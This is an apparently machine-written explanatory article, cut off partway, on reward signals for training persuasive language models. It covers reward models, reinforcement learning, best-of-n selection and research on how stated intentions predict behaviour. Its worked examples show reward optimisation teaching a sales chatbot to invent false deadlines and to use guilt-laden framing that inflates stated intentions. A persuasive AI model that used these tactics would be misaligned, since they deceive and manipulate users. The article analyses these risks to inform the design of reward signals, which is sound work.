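# Stated intentions and observed behaviour as reward signals for persuasive language models

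## What are stated and revealed signals, and how does a model learn from them?

A persuasive language model is a text-generating AI system that its developers have trained or instructed to change what people think or do, for example to win an argument, raise money for a charity or sell a product. Training it requires a reward signal, a measure of how well a message worked. This can be a stated signal, which developers get by asking people (a rating, an opinion, a preference, an intention), or a behavioural signal, which they get by observing what people do (a click, a signature, a donation, a purchase).

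Take a chatbot that a newspaper puts on its website to sell a monthly subscription. The newspaper could score each conversation in at least five ways. They run here from the cheapest to collect to the most consequential:

1. Ask the visitor "How convincing was this?" The answer measures perceived effectiveness, meaning how persuasive people judge a message to be, as opposed to its measured effect. Anyone who finishes the chat can answer in seconds, including people who would never buy a newspaper. The rating leaves out whether the visitor's own view moved at all.
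2. Ask "How likely are you to subscribe?" This is an intention, a person's own report of what they plan to do. It at least concerns the right act. But a wrong answer costs the visitor nothing, and people carry out only some of what they intend.
3. Count a click on the link to the payment page. Now the visitor has done something, though it took a second and cost nothing. A click can come from interest, from idle curiosity or from a slip of the thumb, and most clicks on most links lead to no purchase.
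4. Count a payment, which advertisers call a conversion. The newspaper observes that this person gave up this much money on this day. It does not observe whether the person understood the renewal terms, or would have paid without ever meeting the chatbot.
5. Count a subscription that the customer still holds after six months. This filters out many of the buyers who regretted the purchase and cancelled. It also arrives half a year late, and the newspaper still cannot tell from it whether the customer wants the paper.

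Even a six-month subscription is an imperfect signal of what a customer wants, because many people stay subscribed only because they haven't got round to cancelling. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used data from a large US payment card network to follow customers of ten subscription services whose bank cards expired or went missing. Customers with a new card usually have to enter its details to keep a subscription going, so they have to decide whether they still want it. Cancellations jumped in the months when cards were replaced, for all ten services. Einav and colleagues estimate that inertia raises sellers' revenue by 87% on average if its cause is inattention, and by 120% if its cause is the effort of cancelling. They could not distinguish between the two causes with their data.

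Signals that take more effort are not always more accurate, and a stated intention can sometimes predict behaviour better than observed behaviour does. *Retentive Relevance* describes a survey measure of whether users of a social media platform intend to return. It predicted whether they came back the next day better than the platform's engagement signals did, especially for users with little history on the platform. This result covers only one measure, on one platform, over one day.

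A changed opinion is also a stated signal, and a common one in experiments on AI persuasion. It differs from an intention because a visitor may leave the chat convinced that the newspaper is excellent value but have no plan to buy it.

### Revealed preference

The idea that choices are better evidence than words has a long history in economics, where it is called revealed preference. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices, without reference to mental states. The core of the theory, as Hands explains in *The Road to Rationalization*, is a kind of consistency in which someone who chooses A when B is available would choose B only if A were unavailable. Economists liked that choices are observable, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they have largely not followed Samuelson in equating preference with choice.

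A behavioural signal is a record of what somebody did. Unlike a revealed preference, it does not include a conclusion about what they wanted.

### Persuasive effect

The newspaper needs a comparison to find out what the chatbot caused, because none of the five measures is enough alone. The persuasive effect of a message is the difference in some outcome between people randomly assigned to receive it and a control group who do not.

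Suppose the newspaper sends 10,000 randomly selected visitors to the chatbot and another 10,000 to an ordinary sign-up page. In the chatbot group, 620 people subscribe, compared with 500 in the control group. The persuasive effect is 6.2% − 5.0% = 1.2 percentage points. A sales report would show 620 subscriptions from the chatbot, but about 500 of them would have happened without it.

The same subtraction works for stated signals. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults discuss political issues with language models and then state, on a percentage-point scale, how far they agreed with a set of statements. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the average agreement in the group that the model tried to persuade, minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

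When the aim is only to choose between two messages, the control group drops out. Write $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ for the average outcomes after messages A and B, and $\bar{C}$ for the control group's average. Then

$$(\bar{A} - \bar{C}) - (\bar{B} - \bar{C}) = \bar{A} - \bar{B}.$$

So a developer can rank messages without measuring how many people would have subscribed unprompted, as long as each person sees a message chosen at random. If the website instead shows message B mostly to returning readers, B will appear to sell better even if it has no effect.

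### From signal to reward model

Training a language model involves scoring a very large number of candidate messages. Developers cannot run a questionnaire on each one or wait six months to see how its readers behave, so they usually collect the signal for a limited set of messages and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict it from the text. The reward model's scores then guide the training or selection of outputs.

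A reward model usually learns from pairs of texts in which one is marked as preferred. For a stated signal, a person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. For a behavioural signal, the developer can build the pairs after people's behaviour has been recorded. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) paired ad texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by the times the ad was shown) as preferred.

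The Bradley–Terry model turns these pairs into scores. It assumes that every message has a hidden score, $r_A$ for message A and $r_B$ for message B, and that the chance of A winning depends only on the gap between the two:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one sales pitch scores 2 and another scores 1, the model predicts that the first wins 73% of the time. If they score 102 and 101, the prediction is still 73%. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score does not change the predictions.

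Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters so that the observed winners become likely. For each pair the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser})\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 when the winner is one point ahead and 1.31 when it is one point behind, so training pushes the two scores apart in the direction that people chose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences, so nobody should read the raw score as an absolute amount of anything. The proper tests of a reward model are how often it picks the winner in pairs it has not seen, how well its probabilities match the observed frequencies, and what happens downstream when a developer uses it.

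A pairwise comparison records which of two messages was preferred, but not whether either was good, so one of two weak sales pitches still counts as a winner. The margin is usually lost as well. Lambert describes early work in which people marked on an eight-point scale which of two answers they preferred and how strongly, and the developers then reduced each mark to a win or loss for training. Many comparisons together recover some of the lost information, since a message that nearly always wins will end up with a higher score than one that wins slightly more than half the time.

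Training does not require pairs. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict the change in a participant's belief directly. Developers can also combine several signals in one reward. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) combines intent to donate, the donation itself and a term for people who later change their minds, although it uses simulated people in training.

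### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection

Once the reward model exists, there are two common ways to use it. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so, many thousands of times over. Left to run freely, this process can end in nonsense that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

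$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the reply, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL divergence is a measure of how far the two models' probabilities have come apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of drift. Lambert derives the best possible solution, which is the starting model with its probabilities tilted towards reward:

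$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to", the constant being whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing this expression for one reply by the same expression for another gives a more useful form:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

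Suppose the newspaper's chatbot initially describes what is in the paper in 90% of conversations and invents a deadline ("this offer ends tonight") in the other 10%, and the reward model scores the invented deadline one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the deadline by about 2.7, and it appears in 23% of conversations. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.25$, the odds grow about 55-fold and the deadline becomes the chatbot's usual pitch, appearing in 86% of conversations.

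Best-of-n selection is simpler and leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. The language model generates n candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Hackenburg and colleagues used their belief-change predictor this way, choosing at each turn of a conversation from 12 candidates in one study and 20 in another. If no two replies tie, the selected reply outscores a new reply from the same language model with probability n/(n+1), which is 92% for 12 candidates and 95% for 20. Extra candidates add less and less to this probability, and going from 20 to 100 raises it by only four percentage points.

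Best-of-n selection can only pick from replies the model already writes, which limits how much it can improve them. Researchers usually compare alignment methods by their win rate (how often a method's replies beat the starting model's, with ties counting half) at a given amount of drift. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes an example in which adding candidates raises the win rate towards 0.75 and the drift towards log 2, but never beyond. A model with just two equally likely replies has these same limits. With enough candidates, best-of-n almost always sends the better reply, which beats the starting model's reply half the time and ties with it the other half.

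### Proxies, and the question to ask of a signal

A proxy is a measure that stands in for the outcome one cares about. Persuasion training usually involves two proxies. The reward model stands in for the signal, and the signal stands in for what the newspaper wants, whether that is revenue or readers who are glad they signed up. A click can also stand in for another behavioural signal. Jiang and colleagues say they used click-through rate instead of purchases because purchases were too sparse.

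Optimising a proxy can raise the real outcome for a while and then lower it. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised chatbot earns more reward with new customers as well as old, but the reward only approximates the real outcome. One remedy Lambert considers is to learn from what users do, such as closing the tab or asking for a new answer. These behaviours are also proxies, and he warns that a more specific reward can make training less stable and give the optimiser more to exploit.

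An error in a signal does damage, though, only if it changes which messages the reward favours, because both methods above use the reward only to favour some messages over others. Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores. Penalised reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between them, but adding a constant to every score has no effect. Suppose visitors to the newspaper's site overstate their chance of subscribing by 30 points, whichever pitch they have heard. Their answers would be a very poor forecast of sales, but using them as the reward would train the same chatbot as using the true figures. Now suppose instead that the invented deadline raises visitors' stated chance of subscribing by ten points but has no effect on whether they subscribe. The average error might be much smaller, but the chatbot would learn to invent deadlines. A stated signal should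 therefore be judged by whether the message that scores best on people's answers would also score best on their behaviour.

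## How well do stated intentions predict what people later do?

Intentions are the stated signal closest to behaviour, and psychologists have compared the two for decades. In a typical study, researchers ask people how strongly they intend to do something, wait, and then find out who did it. They then calculate an individual-level correlation, r, which is 0 if people with strong intentions are no more likely to act than anyone else, and 1 if behaviour follows intention exactly. Because this correlation compares people, it measures how well intentions predict who will act, but not whether they rank messages correctly.

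Stated intentions predict later behaviour fairly well. Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw (1988) averaged the results for 87 behaviours and found a correlation of r = .53 between intention and behaviour. Sheeran and Webb (2016) report in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that Sheeran got the same figure in 2002 by pooling ten meta-analyses (statistical averages of many studies) that covered 422 studies. The two averages probably share some studies, so they are not quite independent. Sheeran and Webb add that intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes, social norms, self-confidence or personality do. This is a reason for a developer to ask people what they plan to do as well as what they think.

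Other reviews give lower figures. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, cite correlations of .40 to .48. For exercise alone, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found an average correlation of .41 across 92 studies and 47,548 people. Correlations in individual samples ranged from almost zero to above .7.

Many of these studies measured behaviour by asking people, some weeks after they stated an intention, what they had done. Conner and Norman report a meta-analysis in which intention and perceived control (the belief that the act is within one's power) together explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour, but only 20% when researchers measured the behaviour objectively. For physical activity the figures were 26% and 12%. A newspaper that counts payments measures behaviour objectively, so it should expect results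 closer to the lower figures.

### What a correlation of .53 means

McDermott (2016) writes that intention accounts for 28% of the variance in behaviour, which is the square of the correlation, .53. If half of a group intends to do something and half of the group later does it, a correlation of .53 means that about 76 of every 100 people who intended to act do so, as do about 24 of every 100 who did not. Predictions based on stated intentions would then be right for about three people in four, compared with two in four for a coin toss. With r = .41, they would be right for about seven in ten.

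When the behaviour is an amount, such as minutes of exercise per week, the improvement looks smaller. The typical size of the error shrinks to

$$\sqrt{1 - r^2} = \sqrt{1 - 0.28} \approx 0.85$$

of what it would be if one guessed the group average for everybody, a saving of 15%.

Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the cross‐section* that a correlation between intention and behaviour across a group does not show that a given person acts more in the weeks when their own intention is stronger. Somebody may go running out of habit with no particular intention, or intend to go every week and never manage it. Intentions also vary from day to day. In the daily studies that Jekauc and colleagues review, 50% to 71% of the variation in intentions to exercise was within the same person over time. So a visitor asked "How likely are you to subscribe?" might answer differently on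 another day.

If the errors in individual visitors' stated intentions were random, most would cancel out over 10,000 visitors, and a forecast of the total number of subscribers could be excellent even if intentions and behaviour were weakly correlated. But if every visitor stated exactly double their true chance of subscribing, the forecast would be twice as high as it should be, while the correlation would stay the same. Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, write that the errors in purchase intentions do not cancel out, so average stated intention differs from the share of people who buy.

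### People who intend to act and do not

Correlations don't distinguish between the two kinds of mismatch, but one is much more common in research on health behaviour. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (Rhodes and de Bruijn, 2013) pooled ten studies with 3,899 people and sorted them by whether they intended to meet public health guidelines for physical activity and whether they then did. The cells show shares of all participants and sum to 101% because of rounding.

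| | Was active enough | Was not |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to be | 42% | 36% |
| Did not intend to be | 2% | 21% |

Of the people who intended to be active, 36 out of 78, or 46%, did not follow through. (Rhodes and de Bruijn give 48% in one place.) Of those with no such intention, only about 9% were active enough. Nearly all the mismatches therefore come from people who mean to act and don't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". The correlation between intention and behaviour in the table, with both treated as yes-or-no variables, is r ≈ .38, close to the .41 that Yang and colleagues found for exercise.

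The pattern can differ between settings. In this table 78% intended to act and 44% did, so most mismatches had to be people who intended to act but didn't, whatever their reasons. Few people plan to buy any given product, so with purchases most mismatches can instead be people who bought without having planned to. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) notes that in many studies most buyers had earlier reported no plan to buy. Non-intenders seldom buy, but they can still make up most buyers because there are so many of them.

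Suppose 1,000 people visit the newspaper's website. Fifty say they intend to subscribe, and 20 of them do. The other 950 say they don't, and 40 of them subscribe. The answers help predict who will subscribe, since people who said yes were almost ten times as likely to do so, but two thirds of the new subscribers had said no. A chatbot rewarded only for getting people to say yes would get no credit for those 40 subscriptions.

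Asking people how likely they are to buy something helps account for purchases they don't yet plan to make. Armstrong and colleagues describe an 11-point scale for rating this probability, and fewer people choose zero on it than answer "no" when asked whether they plan to buy. For example, someone with an old car may have no plan to replace it but know that it could break down. Armstrong and colleagues also cite a comparison in which this scale predicted purchases substantially better than other intention scales.

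### Does raising an intention change behaviour?

People who already run three times a week will both intend to run and go running. That produces a correlation between intention and behaviour, but it doesn't show that persuading someone else to intend to run would make them do it. A persuasive model is rewarded for changing intentions, so the relevant question is whether changing an intention changes behaviour.

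Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experimental tests that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a control condition and in which the treatment significantly strengthened intentions. They express the effects as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Intentions rose by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than 75% of the control group and did more of the behaviour than 64% of them. In these units, behaviour changed a little over half as much as intention (0.36/0.66 ≈ 0.55).

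The ratio of behaviour change to intention change was lower for physical activity. McDermott cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau in which interventions raised intention by d = 0.45 and behaviour by d = 0.15, one third as much.

Conner and Norman remark that the effects in such experiments are considerably smaller than the correlations, at r = .08 to .18 against .40 to .48. The comparison makes intentions look worse than they are. The experimental figures relate behaviour to which group a person was in, and the two groups differed only modestly in intention. The correlations relate behaviour to the whole range of intentions, from people who would never do it to people who are certain they will. A fairer check is to ask what the correlation would predict. If r = .53 were entirely due to intentions causing behaviour, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should raise behaviour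 by

$$0.53 \times 0.66 \approx 0.35$$

standard deviations, and Webb and Sheeran found 0.36. For physical activity the same sum gives 0.41 × 0.45 ≈ 0.18, against an observed 0.15. On average, then, the experiments come out roughly where the correlations would put them.

This agreement is encouraging, though it might be partly luck. A treatment that strengthens intentions may also teach a skill or remove an obstacle, and some of the change in behaviour would then come from that instead. And Webb and Sheeran looked only at treatments that had succeeded in changing intentions.

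Messages have about half as much effect on behaviour as on intention. This would change which message scores best only if some messages lost much more of their effect than others. The loss does vary, with figures of a half across all behaviours and a third for physical activity, but neither review compares different messages about the same behaviour.

### When purchase intentions predict sales

Companies rely heavily on stated intentions. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) cites a survey in which 70% to 90% of market research firms' clients regularly measured and used them. Companies usually ask customers how likely they are to buy a product within a given number of months, with five answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy".

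Raw answers make poor sales forecasts, so forecasters calibrate them against past purchases. The simplest method that Armstrong and colleagues tested takes the gap between stated and actual buying in the last period and assumes it will stay the same:

$$\text{share who buy}_t = \text{average stated chance}_t - \text{bias}_{t-1}.$$

If visitors to the newspaper's site put their chance of subscribing at 20% on average last year and 6% subscribed, the bias was 14 points. If this year's visitors average 23%, subtracting that bias gives a forecast of 9%. Another method calculates a separate conversion rate for each answer, such as the share of "definitely" respondents who bought last time, and applies those rates to the new survey.

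Armstrong and colleagues tried four such methods on car purchases in France and the United States and on American mobile phone subscriptions. All four beat a forecast based on past sales alone, in every data set. Averaging the four cut the error by 26% to 43%, depending on the data set, compared with assuming that sales would stay as they were. This is good evidence that intentions contain information about future purchases that past sales lack. It is also evidence from favourable ground, because the researchers deliberately chose products for which they expected intentions to be useful. They list six conditions for that:

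1. The purchase is important to the buyer.
2. The buyer has a plan, at least if they say they are likely to buy.
3. The buyer is able to carry it out.
4. New information is unlikely to change the plan before the purchase.
5. The person answering is the one who decides.
6. They answer truthfully.

A car meets most of these conditions, but a newspaper subscription sold by a chatbot does badly on the first two, because it is cheap and most visitors came to read an article.

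An earlier study by Lee, Elango and Schnaars (1997) had reached the opposite conclusion for cars and houses. To find out why, Armstrong and colleagues ran their own method on the earlier data and the earlier method on their own data. Whichever method they used, intentions gave the more accurate forecasts in their own data and the less accurate ones in the earlier data. They suspect the earlier survey was at fault, because it offered only "yes", "no" and "maybe" as answers and the sales figures did not come from the households that had answered. With only one study on each side, they called for more research.

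In *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997) treat the accuracy of stated intentions as dependent on circumstances, including how new the product is. In three field studies, Alexander (2008) found that consumers who said they would buy a really new product followed through less often than those who chose an improved version of a familiar one, and the difference grew over time. The calibration methods above don't work for a new product because it has no past sales, though companies sometimes use conversion rates from similar products.

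The shape of the relationship also depends on the type of product. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, found that purchases of durable goods rose in a straight line with stated intention. For branded packaged goods, the relationship had a threshold, and a single straight line did not fit.

In the phone data, the improvement over a no-change forecast was 34% at two months, 41% at six and 26% at twelve, though the twelve-month figure rests on just four forecasts. This only partly supports the expectation that shorter horizons are easier to forecast because less can happen in them. All of these forecasts were for whole product categories. In 2000, according to Armstrong and colleagues, nobody had yet compared intentions with past sales as a way of forecasting a particular brand, which is what a company training its own sales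 chatbot would need.

### Why people do not follow through

Sun and Morwitz give three reasons why stated intentions differ from purchases. The stated answer may be biased, which the next section covers. The intention may be sincere but later change. Or the intention may stay the same, but something prevents the purchase.

People's intentions change because their circumstances change. Morwitz gives the example of someone who plans to replace their car within six months but then loses their job or finds that the new model has poor quality ratings. Someone with no plan to buy a car may buy one after an accident.

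People often fail to act on their intentions for trivial reasons. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. People also miss brief opportunities, put off unpleasant tasks, fail to make the necessary preparations, or have second thoughts at the last moment because they did not foresee how tired or hungry they would be. Shoppers may find that a product is out of stock or takes longer to find than they expected.

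Reducing measurement error would close only part of the gap between intentions and behaviour. In one meta-analysis that Conner and Norman cite, correcting for this error raised the correlation between the two from .40 to .43. A mismatch between the intention and the behaviour being measured may weaken the correlation more. Jekauc and colleagues criticise studies in which researchers ask people whether they intend to exercise regularly over six months and then count their minutes of exercise in one week. They recommend that both measures refer to the same act, place and time, such as attending this Friday's fitness class.

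Some intentions are also weaker than others, even when people give the same answer to a survey question. Conner and Norman define a strong intention as one that lasts, resists attempts to change it, affects how people process information, and guides behaviour. Strong intentions therefore predict behaviour better by definition, so the concept helps with prediction only if we can recognise a strong intention before the behaviour happens. The best-supported sign is stability. In seven studies of physical activity, the correlation between intention and behaviour was .60 (explaining 36% of the variance) among people whose intentions had stayed the same between two measurements, and .27 (explaining 7%) among people whose intentions had shifted.

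How extreme the answer is also matters. Conner and Norman reanalysed a survey of almost 1,000 adults who had rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that they intended to do the recommended amount of exercise over the next month. This is the share at each point who later said that they had:

| Intention | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it | 0% | 0% | 9% | 17% | 28% | 33% | 51% |

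Only half of the people who gave the strongest answer went on to act. The share who acted was the same at ratings 1 and 2, but 18 percentage points higher at 7 than at 6. A reward based on the average rating would treat those two steps as equal. It would be safer to replace each rating with the share of people giving it who went on to act, as sales forecasters do with conversion rates. However, these shares come from comparing different people, and a visitor whom a chatbot has pushed from 6 to 7 may not behave like one who was already at 7.

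Evidence on other moderators (factors that make intentions more or less predictive) is more mixed. Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022) reviewed them for physical activity in *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, and Conner and Norman report how many tests found a significant effect. The counts were 10 of 13 tests for intention stability, 13 of 21 for perceived control, 6 of 9 for having few competing goals, and 4 of 5 each for conscientiousness and expecting to regret not acting. These counts are crude evidence because a small study can easily miss a real effect, and several of the counts rest on a handful of tests.

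Past behaviour strengthened the link between intention and behaviour in 4 of 14 tests and weakened it in 7. Sheeran and Webb explain these mixed results with an inverted U, in which the link is strongest at moderate levels of experience. Some experience makes an intention more stable, but with a great deal of experience the behaviour becomes a habit and happens whether the person intends it or not. The reviews disagree about demographics. Rhodes and colleagues found no consistent role for age or income, whereas Yang and colleagues found that age, education, health and socioeconomic status all made a difference, but gender did not.

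Planning seems to help people act on their intentions. *From Intention to Enactment* (2026) describes a study of Chinese undergraduates in which more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly later reported that they had not. Those who did had more often planned when and how to exercise, and had stronger exercise habits and stronger initial intentions.

It is therefore hard to tell whether an intention stated at the end of a sales chat will last. If the chatbot persuaded the visitor, the intention is only a few minutes old. The newspaper could ask again a week later, but many visitors would not reply, and it would lose much of the speed that made stated intentions attractive as a signal. An easier option is to ask about regret before asking about intention. In studies of sports centre use and cervical screening attendance, both recorded objectively, Sandberg and Conner found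 that intentions predicted behaviour better when people had first answered a question about whether they would regret not going. Conner and Norman note that, for screening, asking about regret after the intention question did not improve prediction.

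## In which directions do stated answers err?

When asked, people mostly overstate how likely they are to buy, give or volunteer. But when a yes-or-no question asks about purchase plans, most of the eventual buyers can be people who answered no. A visitor who says she will probably subscribe and then doesn't may have overstated her chances from the start, or she may have forgotten or changed her mind.

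If people overstate their intentions by the same amount after every pitch, the same pitch still scores best. The most important question for training is therefore whether the chatbot's own words can enlarge a bias.

### Hypothetical bias

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the purchase is real. Economists measure it using methods in which a false answer can cost money, such as the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery. A participant names the most she would pay for a mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. She must buy the mug at the drawn price if it is no higher than her figure, and cannot buy it otherwise. Because her figure doesn't affect the price, she gains nothing by understating it and could miss a good purchase, while overstating it could oblige her to pay more than the mug is worth to her. Researchers also ask the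 question with no obligation to buy, then divide the average hypothetical answer by the average real one. A ratio of 1.5 means that people overstated what they would pay by 50% on average.

Estimates of the average ratio of stated to actual values differ widely. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about 3. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) used 83 comparisons from 28 studies and found a mean ratio of 2.60 but a median of only 1.35. A larger update, *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020), found a mean of 2.11 and a median of 1.41 across 462 observations.

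The mean and median differ so much because a ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25.08. Removing the highest ratio would lower the mean from 2.60 to 2.33 and barely change the median. Averaging ratios also exaggerates overstatement. If people in one study state double what they pay and people in another state half, the errors are proportionally equal and opposite, yet the ratios 2 and 0.5 average 1.25. The median is therefore the better guess for a typical question, and the mean is mainly a warning that a few questions produce very large errors.

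Extreme values can also affect conclusions about the causes of bias. List and Gallet found less bias when people said what they would pay for something than when they said what they would accept to give it up. Murphy and colleagues rechecked the data and found that this difference depended on two extreme observations from a single study.

The most relevant review for ordinary consumer goods and services is Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*. It covers 115 comparisons from 77 studies, with 24,347 hypothetical observations and 20,656 real ones. On average, people overstated their willingness to pay by 21%, though they understated it in 16 of the 115 comparisons. The average excludes two comparisons in which people overstated eightfold and ninefold. It was calculated from the logarithms of the ratios of hypothetical to real willingness to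 pay, so that doubling and halving count as equal and opposite.

The true average in these studies may be higher than 21%. Schmidt and Bijmolt define their measure as the natural logarithm of the ratio, but the values they report for the two dropped comparisons, 0.91 and 0.96, are base-10 logarithms. (The natural logarithms would be about 2.1 and 2.2.) If they calculated the other 115 in the same way, the average of 0.189 would correspond to

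$$10^{0.189} - 1 \approx 54\%$$

rather than 21%. It would still be an overstatement, and much smaller than a factor of three.

Schmidt and Bijmolt also compared direct and indirect ways of asking what people would pay. A direct question is "What is the most you would pay?" An indirect method has people choose repeatedly among several products with different features and prices, and infers from their choices what they would pay. The indirect method overstated the amount by 19% for everyday goods, against 9% for the direct question, and by 40% against 28% for specialty goods, which take buyers more effort to evaluate. Marketing textbooks nevertheless favour the indirect method because it resembles shopping. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people may make their first choice almost arbitrarily and then stay consistent with it, which looks like a stable preference.

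Other reviews suggest the opposite. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice formats, though they grouped yes-or-no questions and referendums with repeated product choices. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) reviewed 131 studies and also found that choice experiments reduced the bias. Because the reviews disagree, a newspaper has no good reason to assume that a mock checkout page will get more honest answers than a plain question.

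Nobody has a full theory of why people overstate, but two plausible reasons are that a hypothetical purchase takes nothing out of their budget and that they are unsure what an unfamiliar product is worth to them. Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grew with the amount stated. Their model predicts almost no overstatement when people say they would pay $10, and a factor of two when they say $32.50. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because overstating itself raises the stated amount, so the model is weaker evidence that people would answer accurately about a newspaper that charges $10 a month.

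Stated answers can also err in the opposite direction. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, define the bias without assuming a direction, partly because most travel studies find that people put a lower value on saving time in surveys than their real journeys imply. They also point out that researchers seldom use real life as the benchmark. In their review of choice experiments, 39 evaluations compared hypothetical choices with experiments that had some real consequences, and only seven used behaviour observed in a natural setting. Hu says in an article by Crane (2018), *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, that people in a "real" payment experiment often know somebody is watching, so the twofold gap that Hu and Penn found could be an underestimate.

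A message can almost certainly change this bias, because researchers already change it with a few sentences. According to Crane, warning people that survey respondents tend to overstate cut the gap by 41%. Stressing that their answers had consequences cut it by 95%, and asking afterwards how certain they were cut it by 99%. Atozou and colleagues also report a lower mean ratio in studies that used such techniques (1.42) than in those that did not (2.52). If wording can make people think harder about paying, it can also make them think about it less. A chatbot that never mentions the price and asks "Would you like to see our reporters carry on their work?" will get a yes from many people who would not pay. These experiments tested wording designed to shrink the bias, so how much a sales pitch could add to it is an open question.

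### Social desirability

People also give answers that make them look better, to others or to themselves. They overstate how likely they are to vote, give to charity or pay extra for ethically made goods, and understate behaviour they are less proud of.

*When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts* (Williams, Fitzsimons and Block, 2004) describes a 1980 paper in which Sherman asked 46 people whether they would be willing to volunteer three hours for the American Cancer Society, and 22 (48%) said yes. In a comparison group that had not been asked for a prediction, only 4% volunteered. Predictions about socially undesirable acts erred the other way and were too low. The direction of the error therefore depends on the act. For a subscription, it depends on how people see newspapers, since some feel they ought to support local journalism but few feel they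 ought to have a sports and crossword subscription.

It is harder to tell how much of the overstatement in payment studies comes from wanting to look generous. If that were the main cause, people should overstate much more for public goods, such as protecting a forest, than for things they would buy for themselves. Atozou and colleagues found nearly identical medians, 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private ones. Of five earlier meta-analyses they compare on this point, three found less overstatement for private goods, one found no significant difference and one found more.

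Social desirability bias is the bias a persuasive message can most obviously enlarge. One pitch for a newspaper subscription might offer the crossword, the football results and a discount. Another might tell the visitor that people who care about their town pay for its reporting, then ask how likely she is to subscribe. Answering "not likely" to the second pitch amounts to admitting that she does not care about her town, while "very likely" commits her to nothing, so her stated intention can rise with no change in her plans.

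Some of the rise may be real, because moral appeals can change what people do. Sherman's experiment cannot separate a real change from an overstated one, because he varied whether he asked people for a prediction, not what he told them beforehand. The newspaper could collect answers on an anonymous form after the chat instead of having the chatbot ask. The visitor would then have no audience, but she would still want to think well of herself.

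### Experimental demand

Participants in a study may guess what the researcher hopes to find and behave accordingly, an effect called experimenter demand. This can lead them to give answers that make them look worse, such as a selfish answer because the study seems to be about selfishness.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured experimenter demand by deliberately creating it. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or doing tedious work. They told some participants that the researchers expected people to give (or work, or invest) more than usual, and told others that the researchers expected less. The difference between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations and in most tasks was indistinguishable from zero. When they instead told participants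 outright that they would do the researchers a favour by giving more, or less, the difference averaged 0.6 standard deviations and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 depending on the task.

Other researchers mostly find small effects or none:

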